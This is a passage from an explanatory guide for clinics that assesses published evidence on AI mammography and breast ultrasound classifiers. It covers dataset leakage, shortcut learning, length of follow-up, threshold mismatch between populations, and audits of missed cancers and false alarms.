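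BreakHis is the extreme example, with nearly 100 images per patient. Begum and Kalaivani (2026) report in *Multi-color space image enhancement with weighted fusion and lightweight deep learning framework* that only about 24 of the patients had benign tumours. In *MagViT*, Ashab, Kundu and colleagues (2026) tested a network on five groups of BreakHis patients. It classified 86% of patients correctly in two groups, 93% in another and 100% in the other two. These scores would fit groups of 14 or 28 patients, in which one patient changes the accuracy by 7 or nearly 4 percentage points. The five scores average 92.9%, but the abstract gives 96.4%.

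With so few patients, researchers can't reliably rank competing designs either. Priyanka, Narendra and Rao trained nine networks on BreakHis for *A patient-aware benchmarking of CNN and transformer architectures for breast cancer histopathology* (2026). The largest network had about 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all nine had average accuracies between 91% and 93%, and no difference between any two was statistically significant. If a new network beats an old one by two points on this dataset, the difference may well be noise.

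A paper that reports thousands of images but not how many women had cancer is a warning sign. If the paper gives that number, readers can work out the confidence interval with a free online calculator.

### Look for leakage between training and test data

Data leakage most often happens when the same patients have images in both the training and test sets. A network can then learn to recognise a patient's tissue, or the way a laboratory stained it, and repeat the diagnosis that went with it, which doesn't help with a new patient.

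Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how accuracy changes when images of the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. They trained the same type of network on 2,013 BreakHis images taken at one magnification, first dividing the images at random and then keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. With random division, the network told benign from malignant tumours with 99.4% or 99.7% accuracy, depending on the final classifier. With patients kept apart, accuracy was 92.4% or 94.6%. On the harder task of naming one of eight tumour types, it fell from 94% to between 60% and 64%.

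The test set that shared no patients with the training set probably contained only about 16 people, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. A high score can also occur without leakage. When Bussola and colleagues first trained the network on images of normal tissue from another collection, it reached 98% on the two-way task with patients still kept separate.

They also tested for leakage more directly. They gave each patient a random label, benign or malignant, applied it to all of that patient's images, and retrained the network. Because the labels were random, the network's predictions should have matched them no better than chance. That was the result when no patient had images in both the training and test sets, with a correlation of −0.07 between predictions and labels. The correlation rose to 0.35 when images were divided at random, which could only come from recognising patients.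 A buyer who suspects leakage can ask the developer to run this test, since it needs no new data.

Duplicates cause the same problem, and a split by patient may not catch them if the records are poor. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, compared all pairs of images in BUSI and identified 155 copies, about a fifth of the collection. In eight cases, the same lesion appeared in both the benign and malignant images, so at least one label must be wrong. Another 70 images showed the armpit instead of the breast. Removing all the faulty images would leave at most 529 of the original 780.

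In *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound*, Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues (2026) estimated how many test images in a typical BUSI study have a duplicate in the training set. They split a cleaned list of 761 BUSI images at random 1,000 times. On average, 37 of the 115 test images had such a duplicate.

*Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues, 2025) compares a network's scores before and after removing the duplicates. The network outlined tumours, and the team scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the outline matches a human's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The average was 0.751 on the full collection and between 0.714 and 0.721 on three versions without duplicates. Leakage probably explains some of this fall, but the cleaned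 versions also had fewer training images. The fall is also smaller than the variation within one of the cleaned versions, where scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 depending on which fifth of the images the team held back. The network trained on the best-cleaned version scored only 0.49 on a different ultrasound collection. Removing duplicates makes the internal score more reliable, but that score still doesn't predict how the network will perform at another hospital.

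A statement that researchers split the data "at the patient level" isn't always enough to rule out leakage. BUSI has no patient identifiers (Nizar, Rachmatullah and Supardi, 2026, *CLC-YOLO*), so outside researchers can group known duplicates but can't confirm that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Yet *Federated Privacy-Preserving Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes patient-level splits of BUSI. Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, makes the same claim but counts 780 patients for BUSI's 780 images. Wang also counts 1,875 patients for the 1,875 images in another collection, BUS-BRA, although Nizar and colleagues report that those images come from 1,064 people. Wang therefore split these two collections by image. Wang reports that the average AUC fell from 0.801 on held-back images from the same collection to 0.719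 on other collections. Part of that gap could be due to leakage raising the first figure.

Leakage can also happen through the researchers' own choices. If they set the decision threshold after seeing the test scores, they can put it just below the lowest-scoring cancer and report 100% sensitivity. Using the test results to choose the best version of the software also inflates sensitivity. Suppose a team tests ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on 20 cancers. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average appear to find about 93% of the cancers. With 200 cancers, the best will appear to find about 84%. Real versions tend to miss the same cancers, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

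Even in careful papers, the reported score often comes from the same patients used to choose the version of the network. Priyanka and colleagues kept patients in separate groups, but for each group they saved the version that scored best on it and reported that score. Nizar and colleagues did the same on three of their four ultrasound collections, and say that those results are likely to be optimistic. The MammoWave study by Rana and colleagues had a similar fault. A reader can check for this by looking for three separate groups of patients: one for training, one for choosing the version and threshold, and one that the team used only once, at the end. If the headline result is a "validation" score, the third group may not exist.

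### Look for shortcuts

A network learns whatever separates the cancer images from the normal ones in its training data, and this may not be the cancer itself. If most of the cancers came from one hospital and most of the normal images from another, it can score well by recognising the hospital. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Unlike leakage, it can persist even when the data are correctly split by patient, because the test set contains the same clue.

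Sonographers often place measuring marks on a lesion and leave them in the saved image. Pawłowska and colleagues counted such marks on 127 of the 647 BUSI images with a lesion and on none of the 133 normal ones. A network trained to separate the two groups could partly rely on the marks, and it would lose that help in a clinic that runs the software before anyone takes measurements.

One way to detect a shortcut is to remove the medical content and see whether the network still works. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*, cut 20-by-20-pixel squares from the corners and centre of the images in 13 public cancer datasets and trained four common networks on the squares alone. The networks did better than chance on several datasets, including BreakHis, and the highest accuracy on any dataset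 was 93%.

The team argues that the squares contain no medical information, but in BreakHis even a tiny square shows stained tumour tissue. They also appear to have split the data by image, so leakage could account for some of the accuracy. The method works better on mammograms, where a corner of the image often contains no breast, so a network that can identify cancer from that corner shows that something is wrong with the dataset.

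### Adding outside cancers to a mammography dataset

In July 2026, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues reported a more detailed study of this problem in mammography. They asked whether a developer with few local cancer cases could improve a system by adding cases from public datasets.

The paper's main dataset contains 5,997 digital examinations from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 were labelled "suspicious". The paper gives this as 1.29%, but 149 of 5,997 is about 2.5%. The label records a suspicious screening result, not a confirmed cancer, so "sensitivity" here means the share of suspicious images that the software flagged. The outside cases came from CBIS-DDSM, which is scanned film, and CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms. Both contain images from women with benign or malignant biopsy results, but no normal screening examinations.

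The team cropped every image to the breast and adjusted it to the same range of brightness. They started with a network already trained on mammograms and trained only a final layer to separate normal from suspicious images. They used 70% of the Newfoundland patients for training, 10% for making choices about the model and 20% for testing. Then they repeated the training with outside cases added to the suspicious group. The normal images still came only from Newfoundland, and the test set and decision threshold stayed the same.

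| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

More data made the system worse. At the fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images it missed rose from about a third to nearly half, and false alarms did not fall.

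To find out why, the team kept the same network and image preparation but retrained the final layer to identify which collection each image came from. It correctly identified between 98.8% and 100% of cases from each collection, with an average AUC of 0.9998, so matching the brightness and cropping had not removed the differences between collections. The researchers conclude that these differences caused the fall by making the system rely more on the source of an image and less on signs of disease.

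This explanation is plausible. Every outside image in the combined training data was abnormal, so an image that looked foreign always had a positive label. This clue was useless on the test set, where all the images came from Newfoundland. A system relying on it would give local abnormalities lower scores and miss more of them without raising more false alarms, which matches the results.

But the origin test shows only that information about origin was available, not that the cancer classifier used it. Another of the team's results suggests it didn't. They also tested the systems on sets that included normal images from Newfoundland and outside images that were all abnormal. A system that relied on origin should have separated the outside images from the normal ones almost perfectly, but the AUC was only about 0.65. Unless outside images made up a small part of the abnormal group, this is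 hard to reconcile with the team's explanation.

There are several alternatives:

- The outside cases may have crowded out the local ones. Each training batch had a fixed 20 positive images. Newfoundland could supply only about 400 positive training images, against as many as 3,700 from CMMD, so perhaps two or three in each batch were local. The system would then have had much less practice on the subtle findings in the test set.
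- The outside cases may have taught a different task. Women in these collections had biopsies, and many had clearly visible lesions, whereas the Newfoundland label covers anything suspicious enough for a recall.
- The threshold could have been wrong for the new systems, whose scores may lie on a different scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC fell too.
- Chance may have played a part. A fifth of 149 is about 30 suspicious examinations. If the system had flagged 20 of 30, the exact interval would run from 47% to 83%, and for 16 of 30 from 34% to 72%. Comparing systems on the same women is more precise than these intervals suggest, and all three falls in AUC were statistically significant. But the significance tests treated the four views of each woman as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes them somewhat optimistic.

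AUCs of 0.644, 0.640 and 0.620 are too close together to show a trend in so few women, although the researchers point out that performance fell further as they added more sources. They also used only one regional programme and one network, which was mostly frozen, and a fully trained network might perform better.

A better experiment would test two changes separately. One is to add both normal and abnormal examinations from an outside source, so that origin no longer predicts the label. If performance recovered, the shortcut would be the likely cause. The other is to keep the number of local positives in each batch constant, and a recovery there would point to crowding out as the likely cause. The study is good evidence that pooling such collections can do harm, but the reason will remain uncertain until someone runs this experiment.

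Buyers need to know whether the cancer and normal images came from the same places, over the same years and through the same process. If they didn't, the developer should report accuracy separately for each source, using only cancer and normal images from that source. Even within a single hospital, differences between mammography machines can give the AI clues unrelated to the cancer itself.

### Ask how the cases were chosen

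Even a dataset free of leakage and shortcuts can be too easy. Researchers who need cancer cases quickly often take them from biopsy records, which include women who came to the clinic with a lump. They may then choose normal examinations that nobody found doubtful. These choices leave out the small, faint cancers and the harmless but worrying shadows that cause most of the difficulty in screening.

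Suppose a system finds 95% of obvious cancers and 50% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is about 90% on a dataset where nine in ten cancers are obvious, and about 73% in a clinic where only half are. Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove this error. A dataset can overstate specificity for the same reason if it has few cysts, scars or other benign findings.

Abdikenov and colleagues, cited by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, tested several designs on different mammography collections. The AUC was 0.905 on INbreast but no higher than 0.62 on the Newfoundland screening data. Some of the difference came from the software, since Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues reached 0.737 on the Newfoundland data with a network previously trained on mammograms, but that is still far below 0.905. The INbreast figure is also uncertain because the collection has only 115 women.

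MIAS and the original DDSM are collections of film mammograms from the 1990s. Scanned film has grain and other marks that digital images don't have. Results from these collections may be useful for comparing methods, but a clinic with digital equipment needs results on digital images. The clinic should also be wary of papers that enlarge such collections by rotating, flipping or stretching the images. This is a normal way to train a network, but it adds no patients, and if the team did it before splitting the data, altered copies of one image may be in both the training and test sets.

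A paper's exclusion criteria often show how easy the test was. Cases excluded for "poor-quality images" or "inconclusive findings" may make up a large share of the difficult ones a clinic sees. It also helps to know the size and stage of the cancers, how many were found through screening rather than symptoms, and how long the follow-up lasted.

### What a small study can establish

A small study can rule out a bad system. If software finds only 12 of 20 cancers, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 36% to 81%, so a developer's claim of 90% sensitivity on similar cases is very unlikely to be true. Showing that a system is good takes far more evidence. At the German rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a study would need about 33,000 screening examinations to include 200 cancers.

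Small and medium-sized datasets can also support comparisons when both methods are tested on the same images. Nizar and colleagues added a small component to a network that outlines tumours and compared the two versions on four ultrasound collections. On BUS-BRA, with 1,064 patients, the Dice score rose by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.6. It also rose on the three smaller collections, but those intervals included zero. The BUS-BRA gain is somewhat inflated because the team chose this component from several after seeing results on the same data.

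A small study can also show which cancers a system misses and whether the software runs on a clinic's images at all. Before relying on its accuracy figures, a buyer should:

- Get the number of women with cancer in the test set and calculate the exact interval for sensitivity. Use the lower limit when planning for missed cancers.
- Ask for results per woman as well as per image.
- Confirm that the dataset has real patient identifiers, that the developer used them to make the split, and that someone searched for duplicates.
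- Find out when the developer fixed the software version and the threshold. If this happened after anyone had seen the test results, ask for a new test.
- Compare the sources of the cancers and the normal images, including the hospital, the years and the type of machine.
- Read the exclusion criteria, and ask what share of the cancers came from routine screening.
- Treat missing answers as a reason to discount the result, however high the reported accuracy.

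## Testing the system on independent screening data

Even a sound result on one hospital's patients describes only that hospital. The next check is external validation, in which testers run the finished system on examinations from places that took no part in its development and compare its output with the women's outcomes. Published tests of this kind vary widely in quality. A buyer who knows how the testers chose the women, the threshold and the length of follow-up can often tell whether the reported accuracy is likely to be too high or too low.

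### What makes a test independent

The test should use sites that are new to the system. Developers sometimes hold back the latest examinations from their own hospital and present them as an outside test. But women return for repeat screens, so the same breasts may appear in both the development and test data, and often the same staff take the images on the same machines. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) excluded such tests from their review for the UK National Screening Committee, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*.

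The images should also be new to the system's developer. Three Swedish studies in the review drew on largely overlapping groups of women. If a system had read the same images in an earlier study, its developer could have learned from them. Freeman and colleagues could not check this for one of the studies because that study did not name the three products it tested.

Testers should fix the software version and the decision threshold before anyone sees the results. Only one of the 12 studies in the 2021 review used a threshold set in advance. The version matters because companies keep updating their products. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that a test of Transpara 1.7.0, one version of a commercial system, does not support claims about Transpara in general.

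The test data should come from all women who attended screening in a given period, or from a random sample of them. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) used consecutive examinations from an Australian programme. They counted the cancers found at that screen, the interval cancers and the cancers found at the next round two years later.

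A test can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* (Makita, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean product at a Tokyo hospital, using a threshold from earlier research. But 119 of the 338 patients had cancer, and the team counted women as normal only if their mammograms looked completely clear in both 2019 and 2021. This removed the doubtful normal examinations that cause many false alarms in screening, although the test also included 95 patients with biopsied benign lesions, which are harder than average to classify. The AUC was 0.897, rising to 0.930 when the team excluded ten cancers that nobody could see on the mammogram. Such cancers also occur in clinical use, so 0.897 is the more useful figure, but neither figure comes from a screening population.

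The people who analyse the results should have no stake in the product. Even when a company tests its own system honestly, the analysis involves many small decisions about exclusions, follow-up and thresholds, and each can improve the score a little. In one practical arrangement, the company supplies a locked version of the system, the hospital runs it, and independent analysts hold the cancer outcomes until they have finished the analysis.

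### How the length of follow-up changes the score

The length of follow-up, meaning how long after the screen a cancer diagnosis still counts, can change a sensitivity figure more than the choice of AI system does. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured this in a Swedish study called VAIB, reported in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. They tested three unnamed AI systems on past examinations from three regions, 7,790 from women with cancer and 38,509 from healthy women. They compared the systems with the radiologists who had originally double-read the images, and varied only the length of follow-up.

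At 93% specificity, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93% to 33% as the follow-up grew from one year to four. The last column of the table illustrates why by showing how many cancers in total would produce each percentage if the radiologists found 54 of them.

| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity | Total cancers, if radiologists found 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 58 |
| 24 months | 73% | 74 |
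| 36 months | 54% | 100 |
| 48 months | 33% | 164 |

Short follow-up favours the original readers because their decisions determined which women had further tests. If they recalled a woman with cancer, a biopsy soon confirmed it, so the cancer counts however short the follow-up is. If they missed a cancer, it was usually found when the woman noticed a symptom or attended her next screen, about two years later in Sweden. With only 12 months of follow-up, most of these women count as healthy. The readers' misses in these women are therefore not counted, and if an AI system correctly flagged one of them, that counts as a false positive. A live trial largely avoids the problem if women flagged by either the AI or the readers have further tests.

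In VAIB, the radiologists did better than all three systems at 12 and 24 months of follow-up, but the systems matched them at 36 months. Schurz and colleagues conclude that 36 months is the shortest follow-up that avoids favouring the radiologists. Equal performance is weak evidence that the comparison is fair, because one side may really be better. A stronger argument for 36 months is that it includes the next screening round, when radiologists have a second chance to find cancers they missed.

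Longer follow-up includes cancers that were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the screen, so the 33% figure does not mean that radiologists overlooked two-thirds of the cancers they could have seen. An AI system may also get credit for flagging a breast that later develops cancer somewhere other than the spot it marked. Testers can deal with both problems by reporting results for several lengths of follow-up and checking whether the marks match where the cancers were found.

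### When the test women differ from the clinic's

Even with good follow-up, a threshold chosen on one group of women may not suit another. To test this, Schurz and colleagues deliberately used a mismatched set of examinations to find the threshold at which each system detected as many cancers as double reading. They then applied that threshold to the women it was meant for and compared the results with those from a properly chosen threshold. The ranges in the table cover the three systems.

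| Examinations used to choose the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cancers, older normal examinations | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Older cancers, recent normal examinations | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Only women aged 40–49 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| No extremely dense breasts | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |
| GE machines only, then used on Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
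| Philips machines only, then used on GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

Taking cancers and normal examinations from different years caused problems mainly because the hospitals had changed their machines and software in between. It also distorted the AUC, making all three systems look better than they were when the cancers were older than the normal examinations, and worse when the cancers were more recent. Public datasets that take their cancers from one place and their normal images from another carry the same risk, but here it arose within a single country's screening records.

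Leaving out women with extremely dense breasts did not significantly change the AUC, because there were few of them, but it shifted the scores enough to raise the false-positive rate by about 30%. So a clinic can't assume that a threshold will perform the same on its own patients just because the AUC does.

The manufacturer of the machine had the largest effect. With a threshold chosen on GE images, a clinic with Philips machines that expected 30 false alarms per 1,000 women could get about 160. Two of the three systems showed an increase of that size. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. False alarms would fall sharply, which staff could easily take for an improvement, but the system would find up to a third fewer cancers.

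These mismatches are more extreme than most a careful buyer would accept, and the study covered only two manufacturers. But matching the manufacturer was not enough. The systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines, probably because the machines' models and software versions differed.

### What reviews of external tests have found

In 2021, the published evidence on AI in screening was poor. Freeman and colleagues found 12 eligible studies, with 131,822 women in total, and none had tested AI prospectively in a screening programme. Five small laboratory studies, with 1,086 women in total, all reported that AI, alone or as an aid, was more accurate than a single radiologist. In three much larger studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the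 consensus of two or more radiologists.

By the review's description, 31 of the 36 systems behind that result, often given as 94%, appear to have been entries in one competition. They were tested on the same 68,008 Swedish women, so they were not a cross-section of products on sale. The competition also counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months. Schurz and colleagues argue that this short follow-up probably explains the result. The argument is plausible because the testers set the AI thresholds to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which short follow-up had inflated. A system needs a low threshold to match such high sensitivity, so it raises many false alarms. But Schurz and colleagues did not reanalyse the competition's data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

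A meta-analysis by Ciurescu and colleagues included 26 studies available by September 2026, of which 24 tested a system on data independent of its development. Only four were prospective or randomised. Fourteen studies, with about 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers, reported an AUC for the AI alone that the team could combine. The pooled AUC was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915).

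The prediction interval, which was 0.731 to 0.960, is more useful to a clinic because it shows where the AUC would probably fall in one new setting, while the confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average across settings. The prediction interval is much wider because results differed so much between studies. A system with an AUC of 0.96 could be very useful, but one with an AUC of 0.73 would perform poorly.

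The team could combine sensitivity and specificity from nine studies, and the averages were 73% and 92%. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, such a system would find about 44 cancers and raise about 755 false alarms. However, these averages combine results from thresholds chosen in different ways. Three studies used a threshold set to match a human reader's specificity, four used one supplied with the system, and two used the best threshold, which the researchers chose after seeing the test results.

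Few of the studies allow a direct comparison with people. Only three of the 14 gave an AUC for radiologists alongside the one for AI, and the results went both ways:

| Study | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019 | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| Marinovich and colleagues, 2023 | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| Kwon and colleagues, 2024 | 0.800 | 0.740 |

The team could not explain why accuracy varied so much. The average AUC was 0.891 for enriched datasets and 0.889 for consecutive screening examinations. This is surprising because enriched datasets often contain easier cases, but only five studies used them, and those studies differed from the others in many other ways. Four European studies averaged 0.928, while six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. The products, versions and reading practices also differed between regions, so geography may not be the cause.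 The team tested the effects of publication year and study design, but not length of follow-up. They accepted studies with any follow-up of 12 months or more, so follow-up could account for some of the variation, especially in sensitivity.

Accuracy also did not measurably improve between 2019 and 2025. This is limited evidence about current products, because the studies were published well after the software they tested was released, and some used examinations from as early as 2004.

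The review has weaknesses. The team did not search several major databases, and its first automated pass through the search results identified only 18 of the 24 eligible studies they contained. A second procedure recovered three more, including the large German study, and citation searches had already found the other three. The team rates the certainty of its accuracy estimates as very low. It advises screening programmes to test a system on data from the women they screen and the machines they use before adopting it, which is sensible because the results vary widely.

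### Newer models on outside datasets

Many developers now build on foundation models, large networks trained once on a broad collection of images and reused for many tasks. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (July 2026), Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues compared 15 of these models as starting points for reading mammograms. They left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using one dataset for each of three tasks. They then tested each classifier on whichever of 12 outside datasets had suitable labels for its task. One task was to predict the BI-RADS category, a radiologist's grade of how suspicious an examination looks.

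| Task | Source of training data | Average AUC on outside data, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or no cancer | Australia | 0.526 to 0.718 |
| BI-RADS category | Vietnam | 0.523 to 0.688 |
| Breast density | United States | 0.776 to 0.865 |

The two best models for cancer, MaMA and Mammo-FM, were trained on mammograms paired with text. But training on mammograms did not always help. DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs, came third with 0.677, and its score fell to 0.626 when the team trained it further on American mammograms. A company's statement that it trained its model on a vast number of mammograms is therefore not evidence that the model will work at a new hospital.

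Results on familiar data only partly predicted results on outside data. For density and BI-RADS category, the average AUC fell by about 0.09 on outside data. For cancer, it rose slightly, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the datasets define cancer differently and vary in difficulty. In the Vietnamese collection, "cancer" means a radiologist's highest grade of suspicion. The benchmark also lists 149 cancers in the Newfoundland collection, where Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues report the same number of suspicious screening results. Some of the models had already seen images from certain test collections during their original training.

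The cancer classifier's source dataset had only 234 examinations with cancer, and most of the network stayed fixed during training, so these scores should not be used to judge finished commercial products. The benchmark is more useful for showing how averages can mislead. Mammo-FM had the best average for BI-RADS category because it did much better than MaMA on two unusual datasets, one of scanned film and one of mammograms taken with a contrast dye. The two models were about equal on the other three. A clinic with ordinary digital machines would gain little from Mammo-FM's advantage, so it should ask for separate results on each dataset.

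### The dispute over Google's 2020 study

Outside researchers can test a system only if its developer gives them access. Access became a subject of public argument in 2020, after McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI system could outperform radiologists. In a test on 3,097 American women, 22% of whom had cancer, the system had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 48% and 81% for the original radiologists. Freeman and colleagues later noted that these radiologists did worse than is usual in practice, and that it was unclear whether this was because the cases were difficult or the reading was less expert.

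Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody outside Google could reproduce the work. Google had not released its code, which it said depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware. Its paper also left out important settings, including the learning rates (how fast a network adjusts during training) for two of the system's three networks. Without these materials, the critics wrote, the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology". Several of the critics declared financial or advisory ties to other companies, but anyone could confirm from Google's paper that the settings were missing.

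The critics suggested that Google could publish the code, even if others could not run it immediately, and demonstrate it on a small public dataset. It could also release the trained model with protections for patients' privacy. If the images had to stay private, Google could publish the system's prediction and the correct answer for each case, or let a few independent investigators examine the data.

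McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, answered that the wide release of medical images changes the balance of risk and benefit for patients. They added that unrestricted access to the system could put patients, doctors and developers at risk while legal liability for medical AI was unsettled. A trained model might also reveal information about the patients whose images it was trained on.

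These are reasonable grounds for keeping patient images or a working medical system off the open internet. They are weaker reasons to withhold the training code, and they do not rule out a supervised test by outsiders. That test matters more to a clinic than the code does, because it can show how the finished product performs on the clinic's own patients. Rebuilding the system from the code would show whether the paper described it properly.

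*Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes a package of five open-source systems that users can run on a dataset of their choice, with the accuracy measures calculated automatically. A company could let prospective buyers test a locked version of its product in a similar way, without making it open source. If it refuses, buyers have to rely on results from other people's patients.

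### Testing on a clinic's own examinations

A local test needs enough cancers, but the AI doesn't have to read every examination it takes to collect them. The clinic can use every examination from a woman with cancer and a random sample of the rest, then give each sampled woman extra weight:

Estimated false positives = flagged women in the sample × (all women without cancer ÷ women without cancer in the sample)

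Schurz and colleagues checked this approach on a full year of Swedish screening. The complete set had 867 examinations with cancer and 40,022 without. The smaller set, about an eighth the size, had the same 867 with cancer and a sample of 4,334 without, so each cancer-free examination in it represented about nine. After weighting, its accuracy figures closely matched those from the complete set.

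For example, if a system flagged 300 of the sampled normal examinations, they would represent about 2,770 false alarms. The weighting works only if the sample is random, because it can't correct for difficult cases that staff left out.

Ciurescu and colleagues suggest keeping such a collection as a fixed reference set for testing each new version of the software before the clinic uses it. They also advise updating the set at scheduled intervals. But a set with three years of follow-up contains images that are at least three years old, and the clinic may have changed its machines since then. Schurz and colleagues had to leave out their most recent images because follow-up was incomplete. A clinic can therefore use the older examinations to measure accuracy, but it also needs to run the system on recent images to see whether the scores have shifted.

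## Finding the cases on which the system fails

A test on a clinic's own examinations gives one figure for sensitivity and one for specificity. Both are averages, so they can be high even if the system fails in a particular group of women. Suppose the system finds 900 of 1,000 cancers. It may find 90% in every group, or it may find 50 of 100 in women with extremely dense breasts and 850 of 900 in all other women.

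*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in false alarms. The study reviewed 24,427 screening examinations that radiologists at a US hospital group had read with Transpara. Among women without cancer, the software put 3.4% of examinations in its highest risk category. The rate was 2.7% for women with no record of breast procedures, but about 6% for women who had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave at the biopsy site. These women made up a fifth of the total. Among women who received the highest rating, about 5% of those with past surgery or a clip had cancer, compared with 14% of the others.

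To find such gaps, somebody has to look at the individual errors and work out what they have in common.

### Cancers the system misses

Woo and colleagues in South Korea ran Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial product, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The software missed 154 (14%) of the cancers, according to Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. The team counted a cancer as missed unless the software marked its precise location.

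The system missed 17.2% of luminal cancers (those with hormone receptors), 14.5% of triple-negative cancers and 9% of HER2-enriched ones. Song, one of the researchers, gives a likely reason in *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. HER2-positive tumours often contain calcifications and triple-negative ones tend to be bulkier, while hormone-receptor-positive cancers often look subtle. The missed cancers were also more often small and low-grade, and the women who had them were younger.

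Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the AI had missed judged whether each was visible enough to act on. They considered 95 of the 154 missed cancers actionable. A second review, this time by readers who knew about the misses, gave these reasons:

| Reason for the miss | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense tissue hid the cancer | 56 |
| The cancer lay outside the main glandular area | 22 |
| It appeared only as a distortion of the tissue | 12 |
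| It appeared as faint, shapeless calcifications | 5 |

Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that the cancers outside the glandular area were mostly in the fat behind the gland or under the nipple. A radiologist can make a point of checking those places. But the reasons given for the misses are the reviewers' interpretations, and nobody tested whether the software would have found the same tumour in a less dense breast. Dense tissue is a plausible explanation, since the network the FDA group trained on simulated mammograms also did worst in dense breasts in most cases.

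Song estimates that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed. The overlap was smaller in AI-STREAM, a Korean screening study of 24,543 women that used the same product. Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* reports that the software missed about 15 of 148 cancers, 12 of which radiologists found. But AI-STREAM followed women for only one year, so it probably left out many cancers that both had missed.

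Some cancers can't be seen by any reader on the screening images. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had received a low AI score at the earlier screen. In 12 of the 19, radiologists found no sign of cancer on the earlier images, even though they knew one had since appeared. The other seven had at least a minimal sign, so better software might have caught some of them.

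People and software also miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers missed by AI with 11 missed by people. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. This suggests that a human reader and an AI system could each catch cancers the other misses, but the evidence is thin. Several radiologists had read each examination, and the team counted a cancer as "human-missed" if even one of them had missed it.

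An audit of missed cancers applies only to the version of the software that missed them. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Norwegian researchers ran two versions of Transpara on 737 cancers found at screening. The newer version raised 58 cancers to the top score but lowered 11 others from it. Both radiologists had considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. A clinic that keeps a list of missed cancers can test each new version on them, but it also needs to recheck the cancers that the old version found.

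### What sets off false alarms

In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian audit of false alarms, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) scored 130,031 examinations from one hospital with two systems, Lunit's product and a model from the Norwegian Computing Center. Both systems scored 252 examinations in the top 5%, although both original radiologists had considered them normal and the women had no cancer over the next two screening rounds. The researchers reviewed a random 120 of these and, for comparison, 120 high-scoring examinations that did show cancer.

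| Finding | False alarms, Lunit | False alarms, Norwegian model | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 72% | 68% | 25% |
| Mass without spikes | 13% | 14% | 27% |
| Mass with spikes | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Asymmetry | 11% | 12% | 2% |

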